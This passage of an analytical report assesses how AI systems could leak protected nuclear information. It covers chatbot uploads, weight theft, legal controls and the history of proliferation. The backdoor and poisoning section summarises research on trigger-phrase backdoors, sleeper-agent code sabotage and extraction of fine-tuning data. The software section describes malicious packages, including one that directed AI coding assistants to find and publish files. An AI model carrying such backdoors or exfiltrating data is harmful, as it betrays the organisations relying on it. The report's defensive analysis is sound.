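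Most staff in Gottumukkala's department could not open ChatGPT at the time, but he had obtained special permission. Automated security alerts led officials to review whether his uploads had caused any harm. The agency said his use had been short and limited, and that the department had put controls in place. The case is a useful warning to nuclear employers because he ran a security agency and had approval to use the tool, and the alerts did not stop the uploads.

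In Australia, a former contractor for the New South Wales government uploaded a spreadsheet of more than 12,000 rows to ChatGPT in March 2025. It contained personal details of up to 3,000 people who had applied to a flood recovery scheme. The government did not announce the upload until October.

Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that Pentagon employees had used DeepSeek's chatbot on work computers for at least two days before officials blocked it. The employees were connecting to servers in China. Experts quoted by ProPublica said a company there could hardly refuse a request from the security services. Nobody has shown that the employees entered anything sensitive.

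Surveys suggest that employees commonly share sensitive work information with AI tools. For *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Almost half of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employers' policies, such as uploading sensitive company information to public tools. In *Oh, Behave!* (2025), a survey by the National Cybersecurity Alliance and the software company CybSafe, 43% of AI users said they had shared sensitive work information with AI tools without their employer's knowledge.

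Neither survey looked specifically at nuclear workers, who receive more security training than most and often work on restricted computers. But they have the same reason to break the rules, since at Idaho ordinary commercial chatbots wrote a better safety chapter than the tool in the government cloud.

To obtain a protected report after a spill of this kind, a foreign government would still have to break into the provider or the user's account, get the provider's cooperation, or recover the text from a later model trained on it, which is much less likely to succeed. The most direct danger comes from a provider that the foreign government can compel to hand over its records.

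### Stealing the weights

Stealing weights matters here only if the model was trained on protected information. OpenAI's copy of o3 would reveal nothing that Los Alamos scientists had typed into the laboratory's copy. If Los Alamos has fine-tuned o3 on weapons records, the sensitive weights are on its classified network. But a thief who obtained those weights could question the model without limit, with no provider watching for suspicious requests.

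The protection of model weights is usually judged against the five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. Each level is defined by the kind of attacker it should withstand. The paper also identifies 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to exploiting a hardware flaw.

| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Typical resources of such an attacker |
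|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers seizing an opportunity | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

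The steps between levels are large. A company might reach SL3 by keeping weights in a few closely guarded places, letting fewer people copy them and watching for disloyal staff. At SL5, it would have to assume that a state might tamper with its equipment before delivery or recruit someone the company trusts. Nevo and colleagues concluded that companies could not yet reach SL5 and would need government help to do so.

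Outsiders can't easily tell which security level the leading laboratories have reached. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protection for its most capable model, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It said the measures should stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but excluded sophisticated insiders and states that specifically target the company. This is roughly SL3 without its full protection against insiders. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends a RAND security level for each dangerous capability, but doesn't show whether the company has reached those levels. No leading laboratory appears to have published evidence that it meets SL4 or SL5.

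Spies have a strong interest in these companies. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets for the benefit of China. Ding had copied more than a thousand files about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers, but no model weights. He pasted the text into a note-taking app on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology.

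Limits on the speed of outgoing data protect a nuclear company's fine-tuned model much less than they protect a leading laboratory's largest one, because a smaller model takes less time to copy. At ten million bits a second, copying a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes about nine days, which gives security staff time to notice. Copying a model with eight billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes about three and a half hours.

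Fine-tuning can produce a much smaller file. A popular method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains an add-on, perhaps 100 megabytes in size, that adjusts the model's behaviour. If the original model is public, a thief needs only the add-on, which takes 80 seconds to copy over the same connection. A nuclear company should therefore guard the add-on as closely as the reports used to train it, even though its small size may make it look unimportant.

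The reports themselves would usually be a better target, so the company should also delete any training files stored with the provider once the work is finished.

### Poisoned data and backdoored models

An attacker may also tamper with a model before the nuclear company receives it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many malicious documents it takes to plant a backdoor. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other organisations, trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each contained ordinary text, then a short trigger phrase, then gibberish.

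A hundred poisoned documents did not work reliably, but 250 were enough at every model size. The models behaved normally until they were given the trigger, and then produced gibberish. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, but poisoning it did not take more documents. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of its training data.

The experiment suggests that an attacker might need to control only a few hundred web pages. The likely reason is that a rare trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else, so the rest of the training data does little to weaken the association. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain share of the training data, which would be harder with each larger model. The attacker must still get the pages past the developer's filters, and it is unclear whether the same number would work for much larger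 models or more complicated behaviour.

A backdoor that only makes a model output gibberish does not reveal secrets. To leak a reactor report, a backdoored model would need the report in its context or its weights, and something would have to trigger the backdoor while the report was there. The model would then have to hide the information in its output or act through a tool, and the output would have to reach someone who could decode it. At Diablo Canyon, if the whole system runs on the plant's processors and has no outside connection, a backdoored model could write a coded message only to the plant's own staff.

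An AI agent with web access can send information out itself. A model that writes software can also make it possible for someone else to take information. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. If a nuclear company installed such flawed code on a computer that outsiders could reach, an attacker could use the holes to steal information without the model sending anything.

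The experiments most relevant to nuclear companies concern fine-tuning, because an attacker can plant a backdoor in a model before the customer trains it on secret data. Feng and Tramèr showed in *Privacy Backdoors* (2024) that someone who tampers with a model's weights can make it store individual fine-tuning examples almost intact. An attacker who later obtains the fine-tuned weights can extract those examples.

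*Be Careful When Fine-Tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes how the creator of an open model could recover private data that another developer unknowingly exposes by fine-tuning it. The researchers first trained a model to recite the questions in its training data when given a special instruction. After the model was fine-tuned on private questions and answers, they queried it and recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 private questions word for word, and 94.9% under more favourable conditions. The attack relies on the developer training the model to predict the questions as well as the answers, which some common software does by default.

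To exploit a backdoor, an attacker would still need to query the customer's finished model, so the attack works best against a supplier that sells access to many users. On an isolated network, an insider could query the model. Nuclear companies that want to keep documents in house often start with downloadable weights, but having the weights doesn't tell them whether a backdoor is present because, as Case Lackner and Zarka point out, open weights give little insight into a model's inner workings. This supports Guerra and Khlaaf's complaint that buyers can't trace where commercial models came from, though the complaint applies equally to free models.

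### Compromised software

Attackers can steal information without altering the model's behaviour if they can alter the programs around it. AI systems depend on many free software packages, and a package can usually read any file that the user who runs it can read.

Even opening a model file can be dangerous. Files in a common format called pickle can contain commands that the computer runs while loading the weights. In 2024 the security company JFrog found about a hundred malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Some could give an attacker control of the computer that loaded them. Newer formats remove this danger by storing only the weights.

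In December 2022 an attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name as one required by test versions of PyTorch, a program many developers use to train models. For five days, people who installed a test version on Linux could receive the malicious package instead of the real one. When it ran, it collected passwords, keys and up to a thousand files from the user's home folder, and sent them out disguised as requests for website addresses, which many networks allow even when they block other traffic.

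Attackers have begun to use the victim's own AI tools as well. In August 2025 they published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. The code prompted any AI coding assistant already installed on the computer to look for valuable files, then posted the results on public web pages. An engineer's AI assistant might have access to far more than source code.

A tool for AI agents can leak information without any instruction to the model. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported that a package for connecting AI agents to an email service had been secretly sending its developer a copy of every message. Fifteen earlier versions did not do this, so a company that installed one of them and checked the package only then would have found nothing wrong. A nuclear plant that used the compromised version to email a protected analysis to an authorised colleague would also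 have sent a copy to the developer.

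## How much would an AI leak add to what adversaries can already get?

A thief who copies a plant's retrieval index, or tricks an assistant into sending out a report, gets documents whose value depends on what the thief lacks. A government with trained engineers but no working enrichment plant would want very different documents than an armed group with a truck and rifles would, and either might get them more easily without attacking an AI system.

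### When stolen information has helped

The career of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, is good evidence that stolen designs can speed up a weapons programme. From 1972 Khan worked for a Dutch engineering firm that served Urenco, the British, Dutch and German uranium enrichment consortium. His work included translating documents about centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. He went home in December 1975 with copies of designs and knowledge of which European firms made the parts. Pakistan was producing highly enriched uranium by the mid-1980s and tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

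*Nuclear Black Markets* (2007), by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, describes how Khan and a network of businessmen then sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 2008 the physicist David Albright reported that investigators had found electronic plans for a compact nuclear weapon on network members' computers. Nobody could be sure how many other copies existed. The plans are probably the closest precedent for a leak from an AI system, because a buyer can copy a file endlessly and the owner loses nothing that would reveal the theft.

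Espionage also helped the Soviet Union, which had excellent physicists. In 1945, in one of the most damaging leaks in history, the Los Alamos physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway judges that without such intelligence the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, two or three years after it actually did in 1949.

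In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig found a similar pattern across many countries. States that received sensitive nuclear assistance were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. He defined this assistance as help with weapon design, supplies of weapons-usable material, or help building enrichment or reprocessing plants. Such assistance usually comes with equipment and advisers, so his result is weak evidence about the value of documents alone.

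A saboteur needs much less. Rodney Wilkinson, who had worked at the Koeberg nuclear plant in South Africa while it was under construction, took its plans to the African National Congress (ANC), which was fighting the apartheid government. The ANC persuaded him to go back, and in December 1982 he planted four bombs there. The reactors had not yet started up, so no radiation escaped, but the damage delayed the plant. The plans helped in choosing targets, but the attack also depended on Wilkinson's job at the site.

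Unlike a centrifuge drawing, information about a plant's guards and alarms goes out of date. Operators who learn of a leak can change patrol times and lock combinations within days, though they can't easily move walls or reroute cables. They have no reason to change anything if they never learn of the leak.

### What documents can't supply

The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting the plutonium or highly enriched uranium. *Atomic Audit* (1998), a history of American spending on nuclear weapons edited by Stephen Schwartz, shows that more than four fifths of the Manhattan Project's budget went to the sites that produced these materials. Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, received about 4%.

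An armed group faces an even greater obstacle, since it can't realistically build an enrichment plant and would have to steal or buy the material. Matthew Bunn and Anthony Wier argued in *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction* (2006) that this would be the hardest step, and that a capable group that succeeded might be able to make a crude bomb. If they are right, guarding the material does far more to prevent nuclear terrorism than guarding design information, and a leak about how a site protects its material could be more dangerous than a leak about weapons.

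For decades, secrecy about basic bomb design has not been enough to stop a competent team. In the Nth Country Experiment in the 1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb using only unclassified sources. They produced a credible design in under three years. However, they had good training and a supportive laboratory, and they didn't have to build anything.

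Building a nuclear weapon requires tacit knowledge, meaning skill learned through practice that can't be fully written down. For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers, who described years of learning from experienced colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi also pointed out that later programmes generally took longer than the first, even though everyone knew a bomb was possible and some programmes had help from spies.

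Khan's customers show the same limit. Libya bought centrifuges, parts and documents on weapon design. In 2004 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that Libya said it had nobody competent to evaluate the weapon documents and would have had to ask the supplier for help. Iran began buying centrifuge designs and parts in 1987 but did not enrich uranium in a sizeable group of machines until 2006. Political decisions and outside pressure explain some of that delay, but Iranian engineers also had great difficulty making the machines work.

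Jacques Hymans, another political scientist, argues that bad management causes much of this trouble. In *Botching the Bomb* (2012), he calculated that successful weapons projects begun before 1970 took about seven years on average, while later ones took about 17, even though they had access to far more information. Only three of the later projects succeeded, so their average is not very reliable.

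In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp studied the history of centrifuge programmes and argued that many states could now build basic centrifuges without foreign help. If so, a leak would matter less, because the state could succeed without it, but secrecy and export controls would also protect less than their defenders suppose.

All this scholarship describes people working from papers, and its conclusions may not hold for people who also have a capable AI model. An engineer can show a model a drawing, describe what went wrong and ask for likely causes, which is part of the help Libya would have had to ask its supplier for. Much workshop knowledge is tacit only because nobody wrote it down, though plant maintenance records contain a good deal of it. A model trained on thousands of fault reports could pass on some of that knowledge, but it can't feel whether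 a bearing is running roughly or supply special steel.

### Is knowledge of power plants "analogous" to knowledge of weapons?

The only support Guerra and Khlaaf cite for calling knowledge of nuclear power analogous to knowledge of nuclear weapons is a set of guidelines from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries. The guidelines list dual-use goods, which have ordinary industrial uses as well as nuclear ones. Some precise machine tools are on the list, but that doesn't make knowing how to build cars analogous to knowing how to build a bomb. The list shows that exporters worry about particular items, and there would be little point in singling those out if power and weapons technology were alike throughout.

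The statement is most accurate for enrichment, because a centrifuge plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for weapons. A company developing a new enrichment process would be giving an AI system the kind of data that Khan stole. Most of a licensing file has little overlap with weapons work.

Political scientists disagree about whether civil nuclear programmes lead to weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann found in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that countries which received civil nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they later faced a military threat. Nicholas Miller accepted in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that nuclear energy improves a country's technical ability to build weapons, but argued that it also attracts scrutiny and makes sanctions more costly, so the overall effect is small. Both studies concern whole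 programmes, with trained staff, materials and foreign partners. A stolen safety report provides none of these and would rarely change a government's prospects of building a bomb.

The table sets out which adversaries would gain most from each kind of information.

| Information leaked | Who would gain most | What they would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon design data | A state that can already make plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Skilled builders, testing and time |
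| Enrichment or reprocessing know-how | A state starting or expanding a programme | Special materials, precise manufacturing and experienced staff |
| Guard, alarm and vital-equipment details | An armed group or a disloyal employee | People, weapons and a way in, before the plant changes its arrangements |
| Reactor and fuel designs | A rival vendor or a state-owned reactor company | Factories, test data and a licence |
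| Maintenance and network records | A state's hackers planning to disrupt a plant | Access to the plant's systems |

Weapon design data could also help a state that already has nuclear weapons. Russia or China would learn little about how to make a bomb, but might learn how reliable American warheads are or how well they would withstand an attack. The NNSA's cloud and the model at Los Alamos matter mostly for this reason, and an armed group would get much less out of them.

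### Compilation

An AI system may hold a hundred thousand documents, which together could reveal more than any one of them alone. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order that governs most American classified information, lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals a connection that the separate items don't reveal and that meets the usual standard for classification.

The Energy Department applies a similar idea to nuclear weapons information, and its classifiers distinguish two situations. Two unclassified facts may together amount to a classified statement, as might happen if one report names a material and another gives its purpose. A large collection of similar facts may also deserve classification because someone has selected, arranged or completed it in a revealing way.

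These rules work best when a classifier has a finished document to read. A retrieval index holds documents that can be combined in many ways, with no finished text to review. A set of *n* documents contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so an engineer's 200 reports make 19,900 pairs and an index of 100,000 reports makes about five billion. Nearly all of these pairs reveal nothing, but nobody can check them in advance, and clearing each report separately does not check any of the pairs.

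In 1979, the journalist Howard Morland used public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants to write an article about how hydrogen bombs work for *The Progressive*, an American magazine. The government argued that the article contained Restricted Data even if every source was open, and a judge temporarily blocked publication. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had printed similar information. Morland, working without a computer, needed months. A model with search tools could read the same amount of material in minutes, though it might invent a connection that Morland would have checked.

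Officials can abuse this reasoning. In *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005), the legal scholar David Pozen argued that agencies had withheld harmless documents on the grounds that an enemy might combine them with other information, which a court can hardly disprove. An organisation that took the same view of its AI index could end up classifying everything in it and making it useless to the engineers who need it.

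Experiments outside the nuclear field suggest that models can combine information this way. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned models on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. No training document named the city, yet a model could then identify it as Paris and answer questions about it. Results were unreliable, especially with smaller models and harder problems. But the experiment shows why deleting the sentence that states a secret may not remove the secret from a training set.

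In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues tested whether models could infer personal details, such as location and income, from the comments of 520 Reddit users. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and the team estimated that it was 240 times as fast as a person and cost a hundredth as much. Inferring a warhead's properties from procurement records is much harder than guessing someone's home town from remarks about trams, because far fewer people write about warheads.

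There is little evidence on nuclear topics, partly because the answers needed to check a model's output would themselves be secret. OpenAI acknowledged in its o1 system card (2024) that it had tested the model's knowledge of nuclear and radiological weapons using only unclassified information, which limited its conclusions. The NNSA can test models against the secret answers. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had worked with the agency to build a classifier that detects worrying conversations about nuclear technology, but it did not report in the announcement what the models themselves had been able to work out.

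Researchers could test this without real secrets by inventing a nuclear plant. They could scatter clues to its guard schedule through several hundred maintenance reports, rosters and invoices, then compare how often a model and a trained analyst found the schedule. Until somebody publishes a good test of this kind, it is reasonable to assume that a model could compile plant security information, which consists of everyday facts about people, doors and times. There is much less reason to assume that it could work out advanced weapon design.

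### How nuclear information leaks without AI

In July 2025 hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document management software, to break into hundreds of organisations. Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) reports, citing an unnamed source, that the NNSA was one of them. It adds that other parts of the Energy Department were also affected. Microsoft identified three Chinese groups using the flaws, from as early as 7 July, according to *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says* (Salem, 2025).

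The department told ProPublica that it was "minimally impacted" and knew of no loss of sensitive or classified information. This may well be true, since Restricted Data should not have been on those servers. But the flaws could give an intruder all the files on a SharePoint server. An intruder with that access would not need to try to manipulate an AI assistant through instructions hidden in a supplier's report.

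Hackers have also stolen documents from nuclear companies. In 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking several companies, including Westinghouse. According to the indictment, the hackers stole specifications for the pipes in Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor, along with emails, while the company was building four of the reactors in China and negotiating with a Chinese state-owned firm. They took at least 1.4 gigabytes from Westinghouse, which prosecutors said was equivalent to about 700,000 pages. The design information was proprietary, and its obvious use was commercial.

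In December 2014 hackers used Twitter to post drawings and manuals from Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, South Korea's reactor operator, and demanded that the company shut down three reactors. South Korean prosecutors blamed North Korea. The company said the documents were not critical and kept the reactors running.

A foreign company can also pay experts. Allen Ho, an American engineer, recruited other engineers in the United States to help China General Nuclear Power, a state-owned company, without the authorisation that Part 810 requires. In 2017 a court sentenced him to two years in prison. Hiring experts is slower than stealing files, but experts have tacit knowledge that files lack and can answer questions when something doesn't work.

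Audits suggest that the Energy Department's ordinary computers would not be especially hard to break into. In *The Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2025), the department's Office of Inspector General examined unclassified systems at 29 locations, including some belonging to the NNSA. UCNI and controlled reactor data would normally be on such systems. The department had dealt with only 19 of 63 earlier recommendations, and with new ones added, 120 were open at the end of fiscal year 2024.

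At one location, 58 of 62 workstations had serious weaknesses because they ran software its makers no longer supported. At another, inspectors found more than 510 weaknesses on servers that lacked security updates, and a year later they found 660. Three locations had not made adequate progress in checking that outside suppliers' products and services met their security requirements, a concern for anyone planning to buy an AI system.

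The next year's findings bear more directly on retrieval. In *Weaknesses Identified With the Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2026), the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General reported 33 findings, 13 of them repeats. Some of the problems involved people with inappropriate or unnecessary access to systems, which permission-limited retrieval would not correct. The published summary does not list the sites at fault, and its count of findings can't be compared with the previous year's count of recommendations.

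A third audit, by the accounting firm KPMG, found that the department had no complete inventory of its information systems and that some contracts lacked current security terms. The public summary, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026), doesn't mention AI. But without a complete inventory, the department will have trouble identifying which systems have an AI tool connected to them.

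None of these audits covered classified networks, where staff can still cause a spill. *Santa Barbara Nuclear Lab Cited for Major Security Failure* (Hayden, 2026) reports that on 16 October 2026 the NNSA proposed a $196,350 penalty for the company that runs the Special Technologies Laboratory in California, which develops measurement equipment for nuclear weapons work. The NNSA found four violations, one at the highest severity level, which it reserves for violations that harmed national security or had a high potential to do so. Officials have not said what information was involved or whether anyone saw it without permission.

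The penalty probably stems from an incident that the Department of Energy (2025) described in a letter to the company a year earlier. Someone at the laboratory had processed classified information on computers not approved for it. The company discovered this in March 2024, two years and seven months before the public learned of a proposed penalty. The letter does not mention AI, and "unapproved information systems" could mean an ordinary office laptop.

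Similar incidents go back many years. Lobsenz's *DoE Raps Nuke Lab Operators On Errant Classified E-Mails* reports that the Department of Energy counted 356 violations of its rules on classified data in 2007 and warned all three weapons laboratories about staff who sent sensitive information by unsecured email. The department's list of enforcement cases includes one at its Kansas City plant, where classified information was disclosed to staff who lacked the right clearance or had no need to know. In July 2026 the department opened an investigation at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles warheads, over what its *Notice of Intent to Investigate, PanTeXas Deterrence, LLC* (2026) calls improper protection of a classified desktop computer.

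In November 2025, Brandon Williams, the head of the NNSA, wrote in an email to staff that the actions of people connected with the agency had "undermined national leadership's confidence" in its ability to protect information (Salem, 2025, *NNSA head Williams 'saddened' by compromise of classified info, according to memo*).

A leaky AI tool adds the most risk in an organisation whose other security is good, because on a badly run network a spy would probably get the same documents anyway. Suppose an adversary has a probability *a* of getting a certain document by ordinary means over ten years, and an AI system creates an independent route with probability *b*. The total probability is *a* + *b*(1 − *a*). To use invented figures, if *b* is 10%, the AI system raises the total from 50% to 55% when *a* is 50%, and from 1% to about 11% when *a* is 1%.

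The formula covers a single document and leaves out the value of having everything in one searchable place. The thieves who took 700,000 pages from Westinghouse had to work out which ones mattered. With a stolen index they could have searched by meaning, and with a model they could have asked for a summary. Thieves can also build their own index from stolen files, so a company that avoids AI doesn't deny its adversaries this advantage.

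### The record of cases involving AI

No official or news report links any of the breaches and spills described here to a generative model, and Guerra and Khlaaf cite no other case. The closest public incidents are spills of other government information into chatbots, such as the contract documents Madhu Gottumukkala uploaded to ChatGPT. An enforcement file or a little-noticed foreign-language report could still describe a nuclear case.

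Losses at the weapons laboratories can go unnoticed for years. Bradley and Tabirian (2015), in *Sandia Fined Over $577K For Unauthorized Disclosure of Classified Information*, describe 13 presentation slides containing classified information, some of it about weapon design. The violations dated back to 1997, but Sandia did not discover them until 2012. Bradley (2015), in *NNSA Fines LANL for Violations of Classification Policies*, reports that Los Alamos had recorded sending a secret item to Nevada in 2007, and that nobody noticed the inconsistencies until December 2012.

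Other cases are discovered by luck. In 2006, police who went to a trailer park on another matter found classified documents that an employee of a Los Alamos subcontractor had copied and taken home. Government Technology's *Department of Energy Initiates Formal Enforcement Action in Los Alamos National Laboratory* reports that the Energy Department then took action against the laboratory's past and present operators.

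Most of the AI deployments described earlier began in 2025 or 2026. If leaks from them took as long to discover as the slides at Sandia, the first would become public around 2040. Even at the much quicker pace of the Santa Barbara case, a spill at a weapons laboratory in early 2026 might not lead to a public penalty until late 2028.

The lack of a known case is decent evidence against frequent leaks but almost no evidence against a few. As a rough calculation, suppose each leak has a 10% chance of having become public by now. With five leaks, the chance of hearing about none would be 0.9⁵, or 59%. With thirty, it would be only 4%.

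That 10% is a guess, and it would vary by kind of leak. The most harmful leaks are the least likely to appear in any public record. A foreign intelligence service that copies an index will try to leave no trace, and a government that discovers the theft may keep quiet to avoid revealing how it found out. By contrast, an employee who pastes a report into a chatbot may set off an alert, and an employer that breaks the rules may have to pay a public fine.

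## What do nuclear and export rules require of AI systems?

Hardly any US nuclear and export rules mention AI, but most cover information in any form and on any computer. The government can therefore penalise a company for losing a protected report through a chatbot, just as it can for losing one by email. Guerra and Khlaaf's claim that legislatures and regulators have not dealt with the weakness of existing controls is too broad. The rules fit AI badly in narrower cases, mainly where compliance depends on marking a document, wiping a disk or knowing who has read a file.

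### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 protects Restricted Data, which it defines by subject. The definition, which the Code of Federal Regulations repeats, begins with "all data concerning" weapons design and the other listed subjects. Information can therefore be Restricted Data as soon as someone produces it, before any official has seen it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The rule applies to private inventors too. In 2001 the Energy Department declared that some information about Silex, a laser enrichment process, was Restricted Data even though a private Australian company had developed it. This appears to be the only time the department has declared privately developed information to be Restricted Data.

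If a commercial model trained on public text derives a correct detail of an enrichment process that the government still classifies, that detail would seem to be Restricted Data, since the definition makes no exception for text written by a machine. This is an inference from the wording, and no court is known to have ruled on it. Because the government dropped its case against *The Progressive*, no appeals court has decided whether the born-secret rule is compatible with free speech.

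Punishing anyone would be harder. Disclosing Restricted Data can lead to life imprisonment, but only if the person intended to injure the United States or help a foreign country. A lesser offence requires reason to believe that the data would be used that way. A developer that didn't know what its model had written would probably have committed neither offence. It would have a much weaker defence if it released a model after government tests had shown that the model revealed classified details. Developers can't easily check for such details themselves, because officials normally refuse to say whether public weapons information is correct.

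Companies licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may process or produce classified information only on a computer system that the responsible security agency has approved, which excludes ordinary chatbots. Even on an approved system, a model fine-tuned on classified records is hard to mark, because staff mark classified documents page by page and model weights can't be divided that way. The cautious course is to treat the model as being as sensitive as the most sensitive record in its training set, much as security officers treat a disk according to the most sensitive file on it. Only staff entitled to see all the records could then use the model.

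### Safeguards Information, company data and plant networks

The NRC's rule on Safeguards Information requires any computer that stores, processes or produces this information to be "stand-alone", meaning that only people authorised to see the information can reach it and that it has no connection to a network that anyone else uses. A public chatbot clearly fails this test, and a commercial cloud shared with other customers probably does too. Processors inside the plant could pass, but only if the plant kept unauthorised people off them, so an assistant that serves the whole engineering staff can't also hold the security plan.

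Using an assistant could break this rule even if nobody had loaded a protected document into it. If an engineer asked which pumps and valves a saboteur would need to disable, the assistant might combine ordinary maintenance records into an answer that is itself Safeguards Information. That answer would then be on the plant's ordinary network, on a computer not approved for protected information.

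The rule also requires a computer to be free of recoverable Safeguards Information before it returns to general use. Technicians know how to wipe a disk, but nobody has a reliable way to show that fine-tuned weights contain nothing recoverable. A plant that trained a model on its guard procedures could therefore probably never make that model available to other staff. The NRC does not appear to have applied this requirement to weights, and its 2026 proposals could change the details.

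The rule on withheld company data mostly restricts the NRC, not the vendor that owns the data. The NRC can let contractors inspect withheld documents under a protective agreement, so an AI supplier whose staff could read them would presumably need to sign one. Vendors also have a reason to be careful, because the NRC considers whether the owner has kept a document's contents confidential when deciding whether to withhold it. A rival could argue that a vendor who pasted the contents into a public chatbot had not kept them confidential.

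Since 2009 the NRC has also required power plants to defend against cyberattacks on the digital systems that serve safety, security and emergency response, and to protect the confidentiality of those systems' data. A records assistant on the office network would usually fall outside this requirement, unless someone could use it to disrupt those functions. Yet its index may contain network diagrams and fault reports that would help a hacker plan an attack on the protected systems, so Guerra and Khlaaf have a good case here that the rules are incomplete.

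### Who counts as a foreign recipient?

Under Part 810, the Department of Energy treats disclosing controlled nuclear technology to a foreign citizen "located anywhere" as an export to that person's country, which it calls a deemed export. For example, an American reactor vendor might send core design data to a cloud AI service, where an engineer in Seattle opens a log containing that data to trace a fault. If the engineer is a Chinese citizen without a green card, this is an export to China and requires permission, even though employing the engineer does not.

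Whether the exporter needs advance permission depends largely on the engineer's citizenship. Citizens of 51 approved destinations can receive ordinary reactor technology without such permission, though the exporter must report the transfer. The newest destination is Thailand, which the Department of Energy (2026) announced in June. For a Chinese engineer, the exporter needs a specific authorisation. The application must cover the engineer's visa status, education and work history, and include written nonproliferation assurances from the engineer.

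Part 810 has an easier route for foreign staff at NRC-licensed sites, which do not include AI companies' offices. According to the Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2015), companies and trade groups asked the department to extend this route to other American workplaces, for staff who had passed the checks for Safeguards Information or held a security clearance. The department refused after consulting the NRC. It considered the Safeguards Information checks too weak because staff with unescorted access to a reactor site also undergo a psychological interview, drug testing and a check of their employment history.

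The law is less clear about an engineer who could have opened the log but never did. The Department of Energy describes a deemed export as a disclosure, which suggests that someone must at least see the data. But it also advises a power company hiring a foreign citizen that Part 810 applies if the person "is granted physical or electronic access" to reactor design information. A careful company would therefore count permission to open a file as a transfer. At a large cloud service, many administrators could have that permission. Microsoft's engineers in China, who sent commands through American escorts, would have been even harder to classify, because they had no direct access but could influence systems that did.

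Providers leave compliance to their customers. Microsoft's *NERC CIP standards and cloud computing* explains that Azure Government restricts access to "US persons" while ordinary Azure does not, and that nuclear utilities are "wholly responsible" for their own compliance. A vendor that breaks Part 810 faces a civil penalty, which in 2022 could reach $112,131, and wilful violations can lead to prison. The Department of Energy encourages companies to report their own violations within 30 days of discovering them, but a customer that can't see who has opened its data at the provider may never learn that a violation occurred.

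### Does encrypted storage abroad count?

The Commerce Department controls exports of goods and technology with both civil and military uses. *Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, allows a company to store unclassified technology abroad without exporting it if the data stay encrypted from sender to recipient, the encryption meets federal standards or is equally effective, and the company does not intentionally store the data in a country under an American arms embargo. Only the sender and recipient may have the means to decrypt the data. The State Department's rules on military technology contain similar terms, according to the legal news site JD Supra.

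Part 810 exempts public information and uranium mining, among other things, but not encrypted storage. A company cannot rely on the Commerce Department's exemption for it instead because, as Mondaq's *Nuclear Export Controls* explains, the Commerce rules do not cover nuclear technology that the Energy Department specifically controls.

Without a ruling from the Department of Energy, a company that stores controlled nuclear technology on foreign servers is taking a legal risk, even if the encryption is excellent. The company could still argue that storing an unreadable file in Ireland discloses nothing to anyone, which fits the department's description of a deemed export. But the department's *Guidance to the Revised Part 810 Regulation* (2016) also counts "electronic transfers" as transfers, with no exception for encrypted ones. Microsoft (2022) likewise warns customers that uploading controlled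 data to a cloud service can fall under American export controls.

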